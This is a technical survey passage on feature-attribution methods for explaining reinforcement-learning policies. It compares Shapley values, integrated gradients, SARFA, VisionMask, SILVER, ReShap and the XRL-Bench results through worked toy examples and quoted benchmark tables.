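Some researchers avoid sampling by training a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy. Saulières cites Sequeira and Gervasio, who calculate Shapley values using XGBoost, a library for building ensembles of decision trees. The TreeSHAP algorithm can quickly compute exact marginal values for such ensembles. Another version approximates conditional values, and Mayer and Wüthrich give this difference in definition as a main reason why TreeSHAP results usually differ from sampling results.

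TreeSHAP's scores explain the trees, not the policy network. A surrogate that often chooses a different action from the policy is unsuitable, but even perfect agreement on recorded observations isn't enough. For the drone with two altimeters, a tree could use only the second one and still reproduce every recorded command. TreeSHAP's marginal values would then give all the credit to the second altimeter, which would be correct for the tree but completely wrong for the network. Testing the surrogate on observations in which the altimeters disagree would expose the mistake.

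### Explaining behaviour and value estimates

Most early applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning ran existing software on a policy or value function. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) criticises this work for implicitly assuming that features are independent and for not establishing what the scores mean for an agent. Its framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), defines a separate game for each kind of question.

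To explain behaviour, SVERL uses the probability of a chosen action a. When the agent knows only the features in S, that probability is the average

g(S) = E[π(a | state) | features in S]

over the states the agent visits under its policy π that match the known features. Of all policies that use only those features, this average comes closest to the original policy in mean squared error. For continuous commands, SVERL replaces the probability with the mean command. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* use the same conditional approach.

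The target should not be the number that encodes a discrete action. If 0 means left, 1 means straight on and 2 means right, the average of left and right would be straight on.

In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a vehicle follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Without either feature, the vehicle's probability of turning right is 0.5. At the first sign, adding either the direction or the distance raises the probability to 1, because each identifies the sign. Both features therefore get a Shapley value of 0.25, although the vehicle simply turns in the direction shown. If it instead turned at random whenever the direction was missing, direction would get 0.5 and distance 0.

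SVERL's largest exact example is a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states. Several clues helped locate the first mine, but only one settled the position of the second. That clue got the highest score for the agent's next move, which is a sensible explanation. Most policies have far too many states for an exact calculation, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to estimate the scores instead.

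SVERL explains value estimates by applying the same kind of average to the predicted return. Beechey and colleagues argue, using two examples, that the resulting scores do not show which features help the agent perform well.

The first is a grid of four squares in two rows, where going north is always best. Each step costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 10. The expected return is 8 in the row further from the goal and 9 in the nearer row, so the average is 8.5. In the further row, learning the row lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8, so the row gets a score of −0.5. But the agent would go north even without knowing its row, so its return would still be 8.

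The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position. Every square therefore gets a score of zero, including the two squares from which the agent can see that it must block the opponent's line or lose.

In both cases, the value function predicts the return of the original policy, which can see every feature. Hiding a feature from the value function changes the prediction but not what the agent does. Scores for performance must also let the agent's actions change, as SVERL's third game, for outcomes, does. The action probabilities used to explain behaviour don't measure performance either. For example, a road sign can determine which way a vehicle turns without affecting its return if both routes are equally long.

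Beechey and colleagues conclude that Shapley values on a value function have no meaningful relation to performance or behaviour. The claim about behaviour needs qualifying for a deep Q-network, where a feature can change the action by raising one Q-value more than the others. This effect cannot be seen from the scores for a single Q-value.

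## Which output to explain when a policy has several actions

A policy with discrete actions chooses by comparing its outputs, so attributions for a single output can be misleading. The bird's score feature, s, never affects the action, but at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, every method gives it an attribution of 1 for the flap logit. Every method gives it 0 for the flap logit minus the wait logit, because s raises both logits equally.

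| Method | (d, v, s) on the flap logit | (d, v, s) on flap minus wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | (2/3, 1/3, 1) | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
| Feature ablation | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½, 1) | (½, ½, 0) |

Every method gives s a misleading score for the original target, and switching targets removes that score from every row. The methods still give different scores for distance and speed.

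All of these methods are linear in the network's outputs, so an analyst who already has the scores for both logits can subtract them, feature by feature, to get the scores for the difference. This only works with signed scores. If a feature's gradient is 2 on one logit and −1 on the other, its gradient on the difference is 3, but subtracting the absolute values gives 1.

### Compared with which action?

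With three or more actions, the analyst has to choose which alternative to compare with. Suppose the bird could also glide, with a glide logit of 0.5v + s. At (1, 1, 1), waiting and gliding both have a logit of 1.5, so the bird still flaps. The Shapley values are (½, ½, 0) for the flap logit minus the wait logit, and (½, 0, 0) for the flap logit minus the glide logit. Speed therefore helps explain why the bird flaps instead of waiting, but not why it flaps instead of gliding.

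Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to Q-values and call the results counterfactual Shapley values. For the best action a* and an alternative a, the target is

ΔQ = Q(x, a*) − Q(x, a)

and a second version averages this difference over the alternatives. One of their grid worlds contains a close parallel to the bird's score. In the top left corner, the agent's row and column get Shapley values of 3.2 and 7.8 for moving right, the best action, and 3.2 and 5.8 for moving up. On the difference they get 0 and 2, so only the column favours moving right. Compared with moving down, which is as bad as moving up, the values are −1.1 and 3.1. Two equally poor alternatives can therefore lead to different explanations.

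Because Shapley values are linear, subtracting the ordinary values above (7.8 − 5.8) gives the same 2. Earlier Shapley methods are therefore less limited than Shi and colleagues suggest when they argue that these methods cannot explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their own method trains a separate agent for each subset of features, so ten features would require about a thousand agents. Its scores describe the retrained agents' predictions, which may differ from what the original network computes.

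The runner-up action is a natural default for the alternative because the agent came closest to taking it. But the runner-up can change from one frame to the next, and the attribution scores may then jump even if the observation has barely changed.

### Probabilities and softmax saturation

The probability of an action also depends only on differences between logits, so s gets a score of 0 on the probability of flapping. But a probability, unlike a logit difference, flattens out as the agent becomes more certain. With two actions and a logit gap g, the preferred action has probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−g}), and the slope of p with respect to g is p(1 − p).

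| Logit gap | Probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

A gradient on the probability is about 5,500 times smaller at a gap of 10 than at a gap of 0. If an analyst averages such gradients over an episode, the moments when the agent was undecided will dominate the result.

Saturation also affects ablation and Shapley values, even though they make larger changes to the input. A feature that widens the logit gap from 4 to 10 raises the action's probability by only 0.018, while one that moves the gap from −1 to 1 raises the probability by 0.46. Explaining the logit difference instead reverses the ranking, with scores of 6 and 2. Both rankings are valid, because the first feature adds more support for the action and the second does more to change what the agent does. The logit difference can overstate a feature's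 importance, since one that widens the gap from 10 to 20 scores 10 but has practically no effect on behaviour.

Beechey and colleagues explain what the linearity axiom means for action probabilities. If an agent follows one policy 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a feature's score for the mixture is 70% of its score for the first policy plus 30% of its score for the second. Scores for logits do not combine this way.

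Each feature's scores add up to zero across the actions because the action probabilities add up to 1. In the road-sign example, if the vehicle uses only the direction, that feature gets 0.5 for turning right and −0.5 for turning left.

### Q-values and advantages

A score on a single Q-value shows how much a feature raises the predicted return. If the bird's logits were Q-values, the score of 1 for s would mean that the network predicts a higher return when the game score is high. This would not explain why the bird flaps.

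To separate the two, Huber and colleagues subtract the average Q-value over all the actions in the set A:

A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_b Q(x, b)

They use this to estimate the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The standard definition subtracts the state's value instead. For an agent that always takes the best action, the state's value equals the highest Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is always zero, leaving nothing to attribute.

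Subtracting the average avoids this but lets very poor actions influence the scores. Suppose the Q-values are 10, 9 and −80, and removing a feature changes only the last, from −80 to −20. The feature gets an ablation score of 20 on the best action's advantage, though it doesn't affect the close choice between the two best actions.

### Huber and colleagues' test of five methods

In 2022 Huber and colleagues published what they describe as the first computational comparison of how faithfully saliency maps reflect deep reinforcement-learning agents. They trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods that alter parts of the image:

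- Occlusion Sensitivity covers square patches and measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.
- Noise Sensitivity is Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, which adds up the squared changes in all the outputs.
- RISE applies random masks and averages the Q-values over the masks that leave a given pixel visible.
- LIME deletes random combinations of small image regions and fits a simple model to the results.
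- SARFA looks for changes that are specific to the chosen action.

The researchers began with sanity checks, which test whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and compared the new maps with the originals for 1,000 frames of each game. A map that explains a choice between actions should change a lot once the output layer is random, because that layer produces the Q-values. Most maps did, but those from Noise Sensitivity changed little.

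Covering the image with black circles instead of blurring it made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action's Q-value solved the problem. Huber and colleagues think the original formula responds to a general disturbance across the outputs. This is mathematically plausible because a sum of squared changes over many outputs roughly measures how much the last hidden layer changed, and a random output layer largely preserves that quantity.

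To test fidelity, they started with a fully covered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the image), in the order given by each map. If the map is right, the output should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. They measured this area separately for the Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and for the advantage. These are the average areas for two of the methods and for random maps, with black as the covering:

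| Game | Q-value: Occlusion | Q-value: SARFA | Q-value: random map | Advantage: Occlusion | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Occlusion Sensitivity did better than SARFA on the Q-value but worse on the advantage in every game. Both methods covered pixels in black, so the type of covering can't explain the reversal. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods' maps frequently highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers examined did. Like the bird's s, the displayed score indicates how well the game is going but does not affect which move is best.

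The exact numbers are less reliable than this pattern. Results varied widely between frames, and the researchers had tuned each method's settings on the same kind of test. The type of covering also had a large effect. When the covering was random noise instead of black, random maps had a higher average on the advantage than all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Using grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and blurring for SARFA improved their results on the noise test but worsened them on the black test.

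### How SARFA isolates the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA and illustrates it with a chess position in which a bishop move traps the opponent's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so a method based on a single Q-value marks it as important. Removing one of Black's pawns makes a different move more attractive without affecting the bishop move, so methods that combine changes over all the moves mark the pawn as important.

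SARFA deals with each problem separately. Let â be the chosen action, x the observation and x̃ the observation after the program alters one feature. P is the softmax of the Q-values. Then

Δp = P(x, â) − P(x̃, â)

K = 1 / (1 + D)

SARFA score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Δp measures specificity and is zero for a feature that changes every Q-value equally, such as White's queen. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the softmax distribution over the remaining actions differs before and after the change. If the feature mainly changes the other actions' relative values, as the pawn does, D is large and K is small. The last formula is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low.

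If we replace features with zero and treat the logits as Q-values, distance and speed each score 0.39 for the bird at (1, 1, 1), and s scores 0. But Noise Sensitivity's formula ranks s first. K has no effect here because there is only one other action.

The penalty from K is often mild. If Δp is 0.2, reducing K from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score only from 0.33 to 0.29. SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards, because it puts raw Q-values through a softmax. Multiplying all the bird's Q-values by 10 would not change its actions, but it would raise the score for distance from 0.39 to 0.99. A feature that counts against the chosen action has a negative Δp, which does not fit a score meant to lie between 0 and 1.

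### Learning a separate map for each action

In 2025 Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, introduced VisionMask, a neural network that learns to draw one saliency map for each action an agent could take. Each map m has values from 0 to 1, and the program uses it to blend the image x with a background r:

masked image = m × x + (1 − m) × r

The agent's weights stay fixed while VisionMask trains on recordings of the agent's decisions. Its training objective has three parts:

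- Contrast between actions: the agent should choose its original action when it sees the image through that action's map, and that action's logit should be lower through the other maps.
- Contrast between features: when the agent sees only what the map leaves out, its action probabilities should be as equal as possible.
- Area: the maps should highlight only a small part of the image.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments, including Super Mario Bros and a driving simulator. One measure was accuracy, which is how often the agent chose the same action from the masked image as from the original. VisionMask was the most accurate in every environment, at 87.8% to 99.6%. The most similar method, an image-classification method called Explainer that learns a map only for the target class, reached 84.2% to 97.6%. Comparing VisionMask with the perturbation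 methods is less fair, because VisionMask is trained to produce masks that preserve the action and the perturbation methods are not designed for this.

The contrast between features assumes that an agent that sees nothing relevant gives its actions equal probabilities. This is doubtful, because such an agent may still have a strong default action, as the bird does when it waits at (0, 0, 0). Equal probabilities would then not show that the hidden pixels are irrelevant, and VisionMask might even have to leave some relevant pixels out of the map to offset the default.

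### Several discrete heads

For a policy with several discrete heads, the simplest approach is to explain each head's chosen option separately. No published study seems to compare this approach with a single explanation of the whole action.

When the heads are independent, as in PPO, the log probability of the whole action is the sum of the heads' log probabilities:

log P(action) = Σ_h log P_h(chosen option in head h)

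A feature's score on the joint log probability is, by linearity, the sum of its scores on the heads' log probabilities. Suppose a tank in a game turns right and fires. Seeing an enemy moves the logit gap in favour of firing from −2 to 2, but narrows the gap in favour of turning right from 3 to 1. The enemy's score is +2.00 on the firing head and −0.26 on the turning head. The joint score is the sum, +1.74, and the probability of the whole action rises from 0.11 to 0.64. The joint score shows that the enemy made this combination more likely, but not that it made the turn less likely.

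The joint probability also includes heads that have no effect at the time. If one head chooses between attacking and waiting and another picks a target, the target doesn't matter when the agent waits. The analyst should then drop the target head from the sum so that the explanation leaves out features that affect only the target.

### Masked actions

A masked action has a logit of negative infinity, so any difference or average that includes it is useless. Some programs use a very large negative number instead, which is riskier because the scores are still finite and the error is easier to miss. The analyst should compare the chosen action only with legal alternatives.

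Changing a feature can also change which actions are legal. Puri and colleagues handle this in chess by comparing only moves that are legal both before and after they remove a piece. This works when alternative moves become illegal, but fails when the chosen move does. For example, if the winning move is a bishop move, removing that bishop leaves no Q-value for the move, even though the bishop is essential to it.

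An analyst can either keep the original action mask or recalculate it after each change to the input. Suppose a spaceship can fire only when it has ammunition, and its network's output doesn't depend on the ammunition count because the mask already enforces the rule. With the original mask, ammunition gets a score of zero, which is correct for the network alone. If the mask is recalculated with the ammunition count set to zero, firing becomes impossible and ammunition gets a large score, which is correct for the network and the rules together. Gradients miss this effect even if the mask is recalculated, because the mask changes abruptly.

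### Continuous commands

For continuous commands, the mean of each command is usually the best target. A positive score then corresponds to a physical change, such as more torque or a wider valve opening. Huber and colleagues note that the methods they tested need adjusting for continuous actions. SARFA, for example, relies on a softmax over a list of actions.

The joint probability is a poor substitute here. With a normal distribution for each command, the log probability density of an action a is a constant minus

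Σ_k (a_k − μ_k)² / (2σ_k²)

where μ_k is the mean of command k and σ_k its spread. If the agent takes the most likely action, a_k equals μ_k for every command and the density is at its peak. Its gradient is therefore zero for every feature. Ablation does give non-zero scores, but when the spread is fixed they can't be negative, because any change in the means makes the original action less likely. The scores would not show whether a feature made a robot speed up or slow down.

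A policy that divides each command into bins outputs a softmax over ordered values, so the analyst can explain the average command, with each bin's value weighted by its probability. This is usually more informative than explaining the logit of a single bin, which may fall only because the policy has moved to the next bin up.

### Adding scores over several outputs

A policy with 20 features and 6 commands has 120 scores per decision, so it is tempting to combine them. Consider a two-wheeled robot that reads the free distance ahead, f, and the angle to its target, t:

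- left wheel = 0.5f + 0.4t
- right wheel = 0.5f − 0.4t

For f = 1 and t = 1, with a zero baseline, all of the complete methods give the same scores:

| Target or summary | Free distance, f | Angle to target, t |
|---|---|---|
| Left wheel | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Right wheel | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Signed sum | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Left minus right | 0 | 0.8 |

The signed sum explains how fast the robot drives forward, and left minus right explains how it turns. Someone who saw only the signed sum would conclude that the robot ignores its target. For softmax probabilities, a signed sum over all the actions would be even less useful, because it is zero for every feature.

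*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, published in December 2025, uses a signed sum. Its policy sets the output of up to three air compressors in a simulated version of a tool factory. The policy reads the air pressure, a forecast of demand and each compressor's current level. On a representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller. The study computes Shapley values for each feature j and compressor k, and adds them up over the compressors:

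φ_j(total) = Σ_k φ_{j,k}

By linearity, the result explains the compressors' total output. This total is a sensible target for understanding how the policy controls pressure, because tank pressure depends on the total flow of air. But it can hide how the policy divides work between the compressors. If a high level on one compressor raises its own next setting by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, that level gets a total score of zero. Also, one of the three compressors can only be on or off, so its raw setting is not the amount of air it delivers.

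Pressure had the most influence in every version of the system, usually followed by the first forecast value, and the compressor levels had little. The study suggests that the levels may matter little or that the agent may prioritize pressure and the forecast. Cancellation could be another reason, but it can't be the only one, because the compressor level had a very small average gradient even with a single compressor, where there is nothing to cancel. Separate Shapley values for each compressor would show how much cancellation there was.

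The study also compares Shapley values with average absolute gradients. The two methods mostly ranked the inputs the same way, but with three compressors and three forecast values, Shapley values ranked one compressor's level above the first forecast value and gradients ranked it below. The gradient formula treats the policy's output as a single number. If the program adds up the settings before computing gradients, effects on different settings can cancel in the gradient scores too.

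After only five rounds of training, that same compressor level had the highest Shapley value. The study concludes that attributions are informative only for a policy that performs reasonably well. That conclusion seems too strong, because a badly trained network may really rely on the wrong input, and revealing such errors is one of the main uses of attribution.

Adding the scores' absolute values, as Yao and colleagues did for their robot car's two wheels, prevents cancellation but loses direction and completeness. The total also depends on the commands' units, although dividing each command by its allowed range before adding the scores reduces this problem. It is safer to look at each output separately first and to combine outputs only when their sum or difference has a physical meaning. For two wheels, the sum corresponds to forward speed and the difference to turning.

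### Grouping states by their Shapley values

Some researchers use attributions to build a simpler policy that people can read. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) introduced one such method, SILVER. It computes a vector of Shapley values for each state, groups similar vectors into one cluster per action, and finds states on the boundary between clusters. It then fits a linear regression to these boundary states and uses it as the readable policy.

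SILVER was designed for two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* explains that with more actions, a state may lie close to several clusters, so its position no longer shows which action the policy would take. The number of boundaries also grows, from 1 for two actions to 36 for nine and 153 for eighteen.

The sign of a single Shapley value can show which of two actions a feature favours, but not which of nine. If the target output is the probability of whichever action the policy chose, opposite actions can have identical Shapley values. For example, a vehicle that uses only the direction on road signs has a value of 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, whether it turns left or right. The same action can also have very different Shapley values, as when a car brakes first for a red light and then for a pedestrian.

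The 2025 extension keeps the clusters but labels each boundary state with the action the original policy would take there. It then fits a decision tree, a logistic regression or a linear regression to these labelled states. On Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, a decision tree slightly outperformed the PPO policy it imitated. However, agreement with the original policy predicted performance poorly. A logistic regression for the same PPO policy chose the same action in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. On Road Runner, a tree imitating a deep Q-network matched its action in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network.

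*ReShap*, from November 2026, drops the clusters altogether. It trains the simpler models on all the states that the policy visits, labelled with the policy's own actions. Shapley values still describe which features matter, but they no longer play any part in building the simpler policy. The returns, as a percentage of the original policy's, were:

| Game and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
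|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

A2C is another training algorithm. Its policies for the two Atari games are missing from the table because they took the same action in every state, which any model can imitate.

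Linear regression did badly because it predicts the number that encodes the action. When Lunar Lander's left engine (1) and right engine (3) are about equally suitable, the regression may predict 2, which fires the main engine. *ReShap* acknowledges that predicting action numbers this way makes little sense, but its Shapley-value formula for deterministic policies averages the same numbers, so those scores can have the same flaw. Its formula for policies that output probabilities avoids this by explaining one action's probability at a time.

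The Shapley values are easiest to interpret in Lunar Lander, where the features are physical quantities. Vertical speed had the most influence under all three training algorithms, which makes sense for a landing task. In the Atari games, the features are 16 unnamed numbers computed by a neural network, so a high score for one of them does not show what in the game influenced the agent.

*ReShap* also reports a study in which 50 people used a decision tree to predict actions in Ms. Pac-Man. The questions gave values for features 2, 4 and 12 on the same scale as the tree in the 2025 paper, but the worked example for the new tree uses features 13, 7 and 11 on a much smaller scale. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how well people understand the new tree.

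## Where the methods agree and disagree on the same policy

If the target output is a weighted sum of the features, F(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, feature ablation and Shapley values all give feature i the same score, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), as long as they use the same baseline x′. The slope for feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so it doesn't matter where a method computes it. Replacing feature i with its baseline value changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are, so the order in which features are replaced doesn't matter either. Gradient times input gives the same scores if the baseline is all zeros. The plain gradient is wᵢ, which measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so it can rank the features differently.

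Policy networks are not linear, but some of the methods agree under weaker conditions:

| Form of the target output | Methods that agree, given the same baseline |
|---|---|
| A sum of functions of one feature each | Integrated gradients, ablation and Shapley values, plus DeepLIFT if the network processes each feature separately |
| A single layer of ReLUs or similar functions | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT |
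| A sum of products of different features, such as x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ | Integrated gradients and Shapley values |
| A ReLU network in which the same ReLUs are active at the input, at the baseline and at every mixture of their features | All four |

The last condition is most likely to hold when the baseline is close to the input. For example, the bird's ReLU stays active between (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and (1, 1, 1), and all four methods give (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) on the flap logit. Disagreements tend to be larger when the baseline is far from the input, as an all-zero observation often is.

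### Tracing the bird's scores

Every method gives the game score s an attribution of 0 when the target output is the flap logit minus the wait logit, so only distance and speed are left to compare. The table uses two baselines. The bird is level with the gap at (0, 0, 0), and well below it but hardly falling at (0.8, 0.2, 0). It waits at both baselines, and the target output rises by 1 from either one to (1, 1, 1).

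| Method | (d, v) from (0, 0, 0) | (d, v) from (0.8, 0.2, 0) | How the method treats the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times the change from the baseline | (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | Assumes that it is active all the way from the baseline |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | Divides its output in proportion to what each feature adds to its input |
| Feature ablation | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | Credits each feature with everything that would be lost without it |
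| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) | Averages over which feature comes first |

With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), neither feature can activate the ReLU alone. Changing either one is enough when the baseline is (0.8, 0.2, 0), so less of the change in output depends on the two features together and the methods give more similar scores.

The baseline matters more here than the method. Distance ranks first or ties for first in every row of the first column, and speed ranks first in every row of the second. The disagreement between integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) and Shapley values from (0.8, 0.2, 0) therefore comes from the baselines rather than the methods.

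### Which disagreements are about the model

Comparisons of this kind are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, across six methods and four tasks. They argue that much of the disagreement people report, for example between plain gradients and KernelSHAP, is unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. They recommend checking three things before concluding that two methods really disagree:

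1. Both methods explain the same target output and use the same features.
2. They define an absent feature in the same way and use the same baseline.
3. Neither result changes much with more samples or steps.

Sarpong and Commey go further and say that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods also share a path and a way of changing the input. This is too strict. Ablation and Shapley values change the input in different ways, but from (0, 0, 0) the gap between their scores for distance (1 and 0.5) is half the interaction between distance and speed. An analyst can therefore learn from the gap that the two features interact in the model.

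Other disagreements reflect only how someone wrote the network, as when DeepLIFT matched integrated gradients on only one of two equivalent networks.

### XRL-Bench

The broadest direct comparison on policies comes from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark of seven explanation methods on six games. It covers all four families only loosely, because it uses stand-ins for three of them:

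- DeepSHAP stands in for DeepLIFT.
- Perturbation saliency, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, stands in for feature ablation.
- TabularSHAP, which trains decision trees to imitate the policy and explains the trees with TreeSHAP, stands in for Shapley-value sampling.

The gradient methods are integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. The other two methods are SARFA and TabularLIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs.

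| Game | Features | Actions | Policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 4 | DQN, three fully connected layers |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 2 | DQN, three fully connected layers |
| Dunk City Dynasty, a basketball game | 520 | 52 | Actor-critic, four fully connected layers |
| Breakout | 3 × 84 × 84 pixels | 4 | DQN, three convolutional and two fully connected layers |
| Pong | 3 × 84 × 84 pixels | 6 | DQN, three convolutional and two fully connected layers |

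The sixth game is Flappy Bird, where the results were quite different.

Xiong and colleagues measured fidelity in four ways. Each test changes the K features that a method ranks highest or lowest, and combines the results over different values of K:

- AIM replaces the most important features with zero and records how often the policy still picks the same action. Lower is better.
- AUM does the same with the least important features. Higher is better.
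- PGI adds a little random noise to the most important features and records how much the output for the chosen action changes. Higher is better.
- PGU does the same with the least important features. Lower is better.

These are the results of replacing features with zero in the three games with numerical inputs:

| Method | Lunar Lander AIM | Lunar Lander AUM | Cart Pole AIM | Cart Pole AUM | Basketball AIM | Basketball AUM |
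|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.214 | 0.894 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.337 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.323 | 0.522 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.364 | 0.687 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.215 | 0.779 |

And these are the results of adding noise:

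| Method | Lunar Lander PGI | Lunar Lander PGU | Cart Pole PGI | Cart Pole PGU | Basketball PGI | Basketball PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 5.26 | 4.90 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSHAP | 5.99 | 4.32 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.93 | 4.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Perturbation saliency | 4.85 | 5.53 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| TabularLIME | 6.18 | 3.76 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

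GradientSHAP's results were close to those of integrated gradients, and SARFA's were mostly close to those of perturbation saliency.

DeepSHAP and the gradient methods performed similarly throughout, as theory would suggest for such shallow networks. TabularSHAP did best in every column of the first table, but in Cart Pole, adding noise to the features it ranked highest changed the output less than adding noise to those it ranked lowest. This is probably because the two kinds of test measure different outputs. TabularSHAP's trees learn which action the policy takes, and AIM and AUM count changes of action. PGI and PGU measure the output for one action, which in Lunar Lander seems to be a Q-value, since changes of 5 or 6 are too large for a probability. Huber and colleagues found a similar reversal between tests based on Q-values and tests based on advantages.

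Perturbation saliency did badly in Lunar Lander and Cart Pole. In Lunar Lander, zeroing the features it identified as important left the action unchanged slightly more often than zeroing those it identified as unimportant. This is weak evidence against feature ablation, because Xiong and colleagues describe the method as blurring, and blurring a list of a position, a speed and an angle has no clear meaning. In the basketball game, perturbation saliency beat DeepSHAP and integrated gradients on every measure except AIM.

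The scoring also put perturbation saliency and SARFA at a disadvantage. The benchmark ranked each method's features once by signed score and once by absolute score, and kept the better result. Perturbation saliency and SARFA produce only positive scores, so their two rankings were identical, while the other methods could benefit from having two different rankings.

On images, the benchmark compared only the five methods that do not need numerical features. Three of them show the pattern:

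| Method | Breakout AIM | Breakout AUM | Breakout PGI | Breakout PGU | Pong AIM | Pong AUM | Pong PGI | Pong PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.16 | 0.63 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 2.27 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.81 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.26 | 0.39 | 1.37 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.35 | 1.08 |

DeepSHAP and integrated gradients are clearly better than perturbation saliency at finding unimportant pixels in Breakout. In Pong, the zero-replacement test hardly separates the methods and mostly shows that this agent cannot play from a damaged image. Even with the pixels each method ranked lowest removed, the agent chose its original action no more than about 17% of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random among six actions.

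### Stability and running time

Xiong and colleagues also changed each observation slightly and divided the largest relative change in the scores by the relative change in the observation. Lower values mean more stable explanations:

| Method | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Basketball | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 2.65 | 30.73 | 1.02 | – | – |
| DeepSHAP | 2.62 | 21.10 | 1.26 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
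| Integrated gradients | 2.80 | 13.71 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| GradientSHAP | 3.13 | 18.52 | 1.42 | 0.66 | 5.49 |
| Perturbation saliency | 4.88 | 54.69 | 1.36 | 0.65 | 3.57 |

DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were usually among the most stable. GradientSHAP's high value in Pong may come from its random draws, which add their own variation. Stability doesn't show whether scores are right, because a method that gave every observation the same scores would be perfectly stable. The measure also exaggerates changes in scores close to zero, because it divides by the original score.

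All seven methods took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation in Lunar Lander. In the basketball game, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds, presumably not counting the time to train the trees, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took about 10 seconds. In Breakout, DeepSHAP was the fastest at 0.234 seconds.

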